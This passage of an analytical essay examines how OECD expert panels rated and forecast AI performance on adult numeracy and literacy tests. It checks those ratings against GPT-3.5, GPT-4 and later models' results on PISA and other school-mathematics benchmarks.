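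The result was the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD released in June 2025. They are nine scales covering areas such as language, problem solving, creativity, vision and social interaction. Numeracy does not have its own scale. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. On each scale, the OECD places AI at the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably.

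A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Experts assess whether existing tests are relevant and what their results mean. The higher levels often lack solid measurements, so experts estimate AI's performance there themselves. The indicators therefore still depend on expert opinion, especially for the abilities hardest to test.

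The *AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (OECD, 2025) lists five of the 11 first-round experts as authors of the indicators and three more as reviewers and advisers. These eight include some of the highest numeracy raters, such as Yvette Graham and Anthony Cohn, and some of the lowest, such as José Hernández-Orallo and Michael Witbrock. The chapter on how the OECD built the indicators gives the number of experts but no measure of how far they agreed, whereas the PIAAC studies published each expert's average and the distribution of ratings for every question.

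The OECD calls the indicators a beta version, partly because it wants a firmer consensus among AI researchers and psychologists. It also planned an expert panel, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, to answer monthly surveys from 2026.

Scope is still a problem because the ratings describe the state of the art across many kinds of AI, so a particular system may lack some of the abilities at its level. The OECD also warns that narrow, low-level capabilities may be hard to integrate into one general system, as the pessimists had said about the numeracy test.

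In 2026 the OECD used the indicators to build a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. It compares AI's level on the nine scales with the levels an occupation requires and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A smaller gap means AI is closer to having the abilities the job requires. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The OECD does not present the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and how organisations adopt AI. If experts place AI one level too high on a scale, every occupation that relies heavily on that ability could look more exposed than it is.

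## Did the ratings match what AI models could do?

The experts' ratings matched one AI model's performance fairly well on a small set of school science questions. Their numeracy ratings remain largely unchecked, because nobody appears to have published a direct test of an AI model on the PIAAC questions.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after the first round. The follow-up report discusses ChatGPT only in a box in the chapter *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, and gives no test scores for it. ChatGPT ran on an upgraded version of GPT-3, the model the experts often had in mind when they rated AI. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then trained it to produce the kinds of answers people ranked highly. This made the model better at following instructions, although the OECD noted that it still gave plausible but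 false answers and often failed to ask for clarification when a request was incomplete.

### Sixteen science questions

In 2023 the OECD commissioned AI researchers to run GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on PISA questions. Experts had already rated 16 of the science questions in 2022, so Volume 2 could compare their ratings directly with the model's results. GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the 16, including all those at the two easiest levels. The table sorts the questions by whether the experts' average confidence in AI was above or below 50%.

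| Experts' average confidence | GPT-3.5 solved | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 2 |

If an average above 50% counts as a Yes, the experts were right on 13 of the 16 questions. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have gotten 12 right by answering Yes every time. The experts rated three questions as likely failures, and AI failed two of them. Three questions chosen at random would include at least two of the four failures about 14% of the time, so getting two right could easily be luck.

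The OECD concluded that experts can correctly assess current AI, even though they are uncertain about many things. The experts' average ratings support this better than the count of their right and wrong answers. The three questions they got wrong had average ratings fairly close to 50% (47%, 55% and 62%), and GPT-3.5 solved every question rated above 62%. Their average confidence across all 20 science questions was 61%, which implies about 10 successes in 16. GPT-3.5 solved 12, so the experts were close and, if anything, slightly too cautious.

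But the experts may have needed little knowledge of AI to do this well. They gave lower ratings to questions that students find harder, and GPT-3.5 also did worse on those questions. Someone who had seen only the PISA difficulty levels might have made similar predictions. The OECD had also published all the questions before the study, so some may have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

The choice of science also limits the conclusion. The experts had not split over science questions, which are mostly text, so their accuracy there is little evidence of whether the optimists or the pessimists were right about charts, maps and photographs.

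### The model had no year to prepare

The experts had rated a system that a major commercial project could adapt to the test within a year, while the researchers tested GPT-3.5 without adaptation. When GPT-3.5 solved a question, that supports a Yes rating, since an adapted system could presumably solve it too. Its failures don't refute a Yes, because a year of work might have fixed the problem.

This means that the two ratings of 55% and 62% were not necessarily mistakes, and that the experts' two correct predictions of failure do not show that an adapted system would have failed. Only the 12 questions that GPT-3.5 solved provide a clear check, so the comparison can show that the experts were too pessimistic but not that they were too optimistic. The experts favoured AI on 11 of the 12, but someone who always answered Yes would have been right about all of them.

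OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one year after GPT-3.5, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much could change in a year. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-4 solved 84% of the PISA science questions in the direct tests, compared with 66% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was a new model, whereas the instructions had asked experts to imagine adapting existing techniques. Even so, an improvement this large suggests that a single model's failures are a poor guide to what a well-funded team could have built.

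### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA

The direct tests also covered reading and mathematics, and the models scored by far the lowest in mathematics. The mathematics scores in the table come from the summary of the original report, the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023), and the other scores come from the OECD's later web page.

| PISA subject | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% | Lower than both models |
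| Science | 66% | 84% | Lower than both models |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% | 51% |

The OECD has published other figures for the same comparison. In *ChatGPT and PISA*, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, reported that GPT-4's predecessor scored 28% in mathematics and 65% in science, and that GPT-4 scored 46% and 85%. His science figures differ from those in the original report by only a point, but GPT-4's improvement in mathematics is 18 points in his figures and 5 in the original report. Schleicher does not say which questions he counted, so the original report is the better source. On either set of figures, both models did worse at mathematics than the students.

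The OECD's summaries sometimes overstate the result. Its web page lists mathematics among the areas where AI is "starting to outpace humans", but also reports that both models scored below students in the subject.

The level of the mathematics does not fully explain the low scores. In Volume 2, the OECD cites a 2023 study in which Frieder and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well on undergraduate mathematics but often failed at graduate level. A model that can do undergraduate mathematics should find the calculations in a test for 15-year-olds easy. But PISA questions often set the mathematics in a practical situation and may include a diagram or graph, and GPT-3.5 could process only text. Part of the difficulty may therefore have been extracting the mathematical problem from the question, as the experts had said about PIAAC numeracy.

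How GPT-4 compared with students in mathematics depended on the test, and it did much better in later studies that used American school tests. *Evaluating chatGPT-4 and chatGPT-4o* (2024) compared the two models with US students on mathematics questions for grades 4, 8 and 12 from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Both models generally beat the students, although they did worse on geometry and measurement than on algebra. Kaya and Yavuz, in *Can Generative AI and ChatGPT Break Human Supremacy in Mathematics*, also found that the models outperformed most students on 60 questions from the same assessment.

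### Which numeracy camp was right?

The PISA mathematics results fit the pessimists' view better, but only if the question is whether one general system could do the whole test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both general systems, and even GPT-4, which came out 15 months after the first round, failed on 60% of the mathematics questions. PISA mathematics and PIAAC numeracy are different tests, but they are about equally hard for the people who take them. Students answered 51% of the PISA questions correctly, and the OECD estimates that an average adult would answer 57% of the PIAAC questions correctly.

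An earlier study described by the OECD supports the same conclusion. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks, whose ratings were later the lowest in the second round, and his colleagues gave AI models 57 tests in subjects from mathematics to law. The largest version of GPT-3 averaged 44%, and quantitative subjects were among its worst.

However, the five lowest raters were more pessimistic about AI than these results justify. Their numeracy ratings averaged 20% or less, while the two models scored 35% and 40% on PISA mathematics without adaptation.

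The optimists' view is harder to check, because the OECD tested none of the specialised programs they had imagined. A specialised chart reader might have succeeded where a general model failed. The results are evidence only against treating the panel's numeracy score of 66% as the score of a general model.

Three of the four second-round specialists had said the imagined project would succeed in less than a year. GPT-4 scored 40% on PISA mathematics six months after the second round, which offers little support for their claim. However, the project would have had more time and could have trained its system specifically for the test.

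### The forecasts for 2026

The OECD also asked experts in both studies what AI would be able to do in 2026. The table shows their forecasts under the majority rule for the two highest difficulty levels.

| Who made the forecast | Literacy, Level 3 | Literacy, Level 4 and above | Numeracy, Level 3 | Numeracy, Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts, 2016 | 91% | 80% | 86% | 40% |
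| 11 first-round experts, 2021 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The four second-round specialists also forecast 100% in numeracy, but they rated the test as a whole instead of question by question. According to the OECD, the experts in the follow-up study were optimistic because of new benchmarks for mathematical reasoning and growing interest in models that could process several formats at once.

Under the majority rule, a forecast could be 100% even if some experts did not expect AI to get full marks.

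The 2016 forecasts came from Ernest Davis, Kenneth Forbus and Arthur Graesser, who had given AI the three lowest numeracy ratings in the pilot study. They forecast 40% for the hardest questions, while the full panel had rated the AI of 2016 at 75%. As with the apparent fall in numeracy, the difference came from comparing different groups of people, so it doesn't mean that AI was expected to get worse over the next ten years. There were also so few of these questions that 40% must mean two out of five.

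All three men later served on the first-round panel, which forecast full marks. By then they had seen five more years of progress and were forecasting five years ahead instead of ten. The experts told the OECD that they were used to forecasting three to five years ahead because they often do so in grant applications.

### How the forecasts have held up

The year is nearly over, but without a direct test on PIAAC, the forecasts can be checked only against results on similar questions. The OECD's more recent work does not make up for the missing test. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD promised to update its AI Capability Indicators in early 2026, but the indicators have no separate scale for numeracy.

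*PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison in style, but it uses older models. It contains 122 PISA questions that can't be answered without an image. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 71% of the English versions correctly. It had particular trouble with spatial and geometric reasoning, such as counting dice as seen from above. It did much better on graphs and quantities, with error rates of around 30% in some languages.

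Haller and colleagues also estimated the models' scores on the official PISA scale, using the few questions with published difficulty ratings. They warn that these scores are only a rough indication because there were so few questions. GPT-4o answered all of these reading questions correctly. In mathematics it scored 576 in English, compared with an average of 465 for US students in 2022. For GPT-4o and several other models, Haller and colleagues' table contradicts their statement that the models did worse than human test takers in mathematics.

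More recent models do considerably better on school mathematics and science. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) tested models that can process images on school exam questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. On individual questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87% and GPT-5 scored 83%. In a second setting, labelled "Exam", their accuracy fell by 28 to 32 points, to between 50% and 60%.

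AI models can still do poorly on questions that involve figures. In *MATH-PT* (2026), a set of mathematics questions in Portuguese, GPT-5 scored between 88% and 100% at the two easiest levels, but even the leading models lost 10 to 20 points on European Portuguese questions that described a figure in code. In *MathVis* (2026), models had to draw mathematical figures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 31% of 512 questions at the first attempt, on 38% at least once in three attempts, and on 24% in all three. This result is weak evidence about the forecasts, because PIAAC mostly asks people to read figures and not to draw them, but it shows that work with figures can remain hard for a model that is strong elsewhere.

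The literacy forecast was probably close to right. GPT-4 solved 85% of the PISA reading questions in 2023, and models have improved a lot since then. In numeracy, the forecast of 40% for the hardest questions now looks much too low, since current models do well on school questions that require more advanced mathematics. The forecast of 100% is plausible for questions based on text, tables and simple charts, but less certain for questions like the one with the packaged bottles, where the difficulty is in interpreting the picture.

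Full marks are also a demanding standard. Suppose that a model has a 97% chance of answering each of the 56 numeracy questions correctly, and that its mistakes are independent. It would average about 54 correct answers, but its chance of getting all 56 right in one attempt would be

0.97⁵⁶ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

Such a model would do better than an adult in the middle of Level 4, who would answer about 90% of the questions correctly. To check the forecast fairly, the OECD would have to decide whether a model must get every question right in a single attempt or only solve each one most of the time. It would also have to decide whether one model must answer all the questions, the issue that divided the experts.
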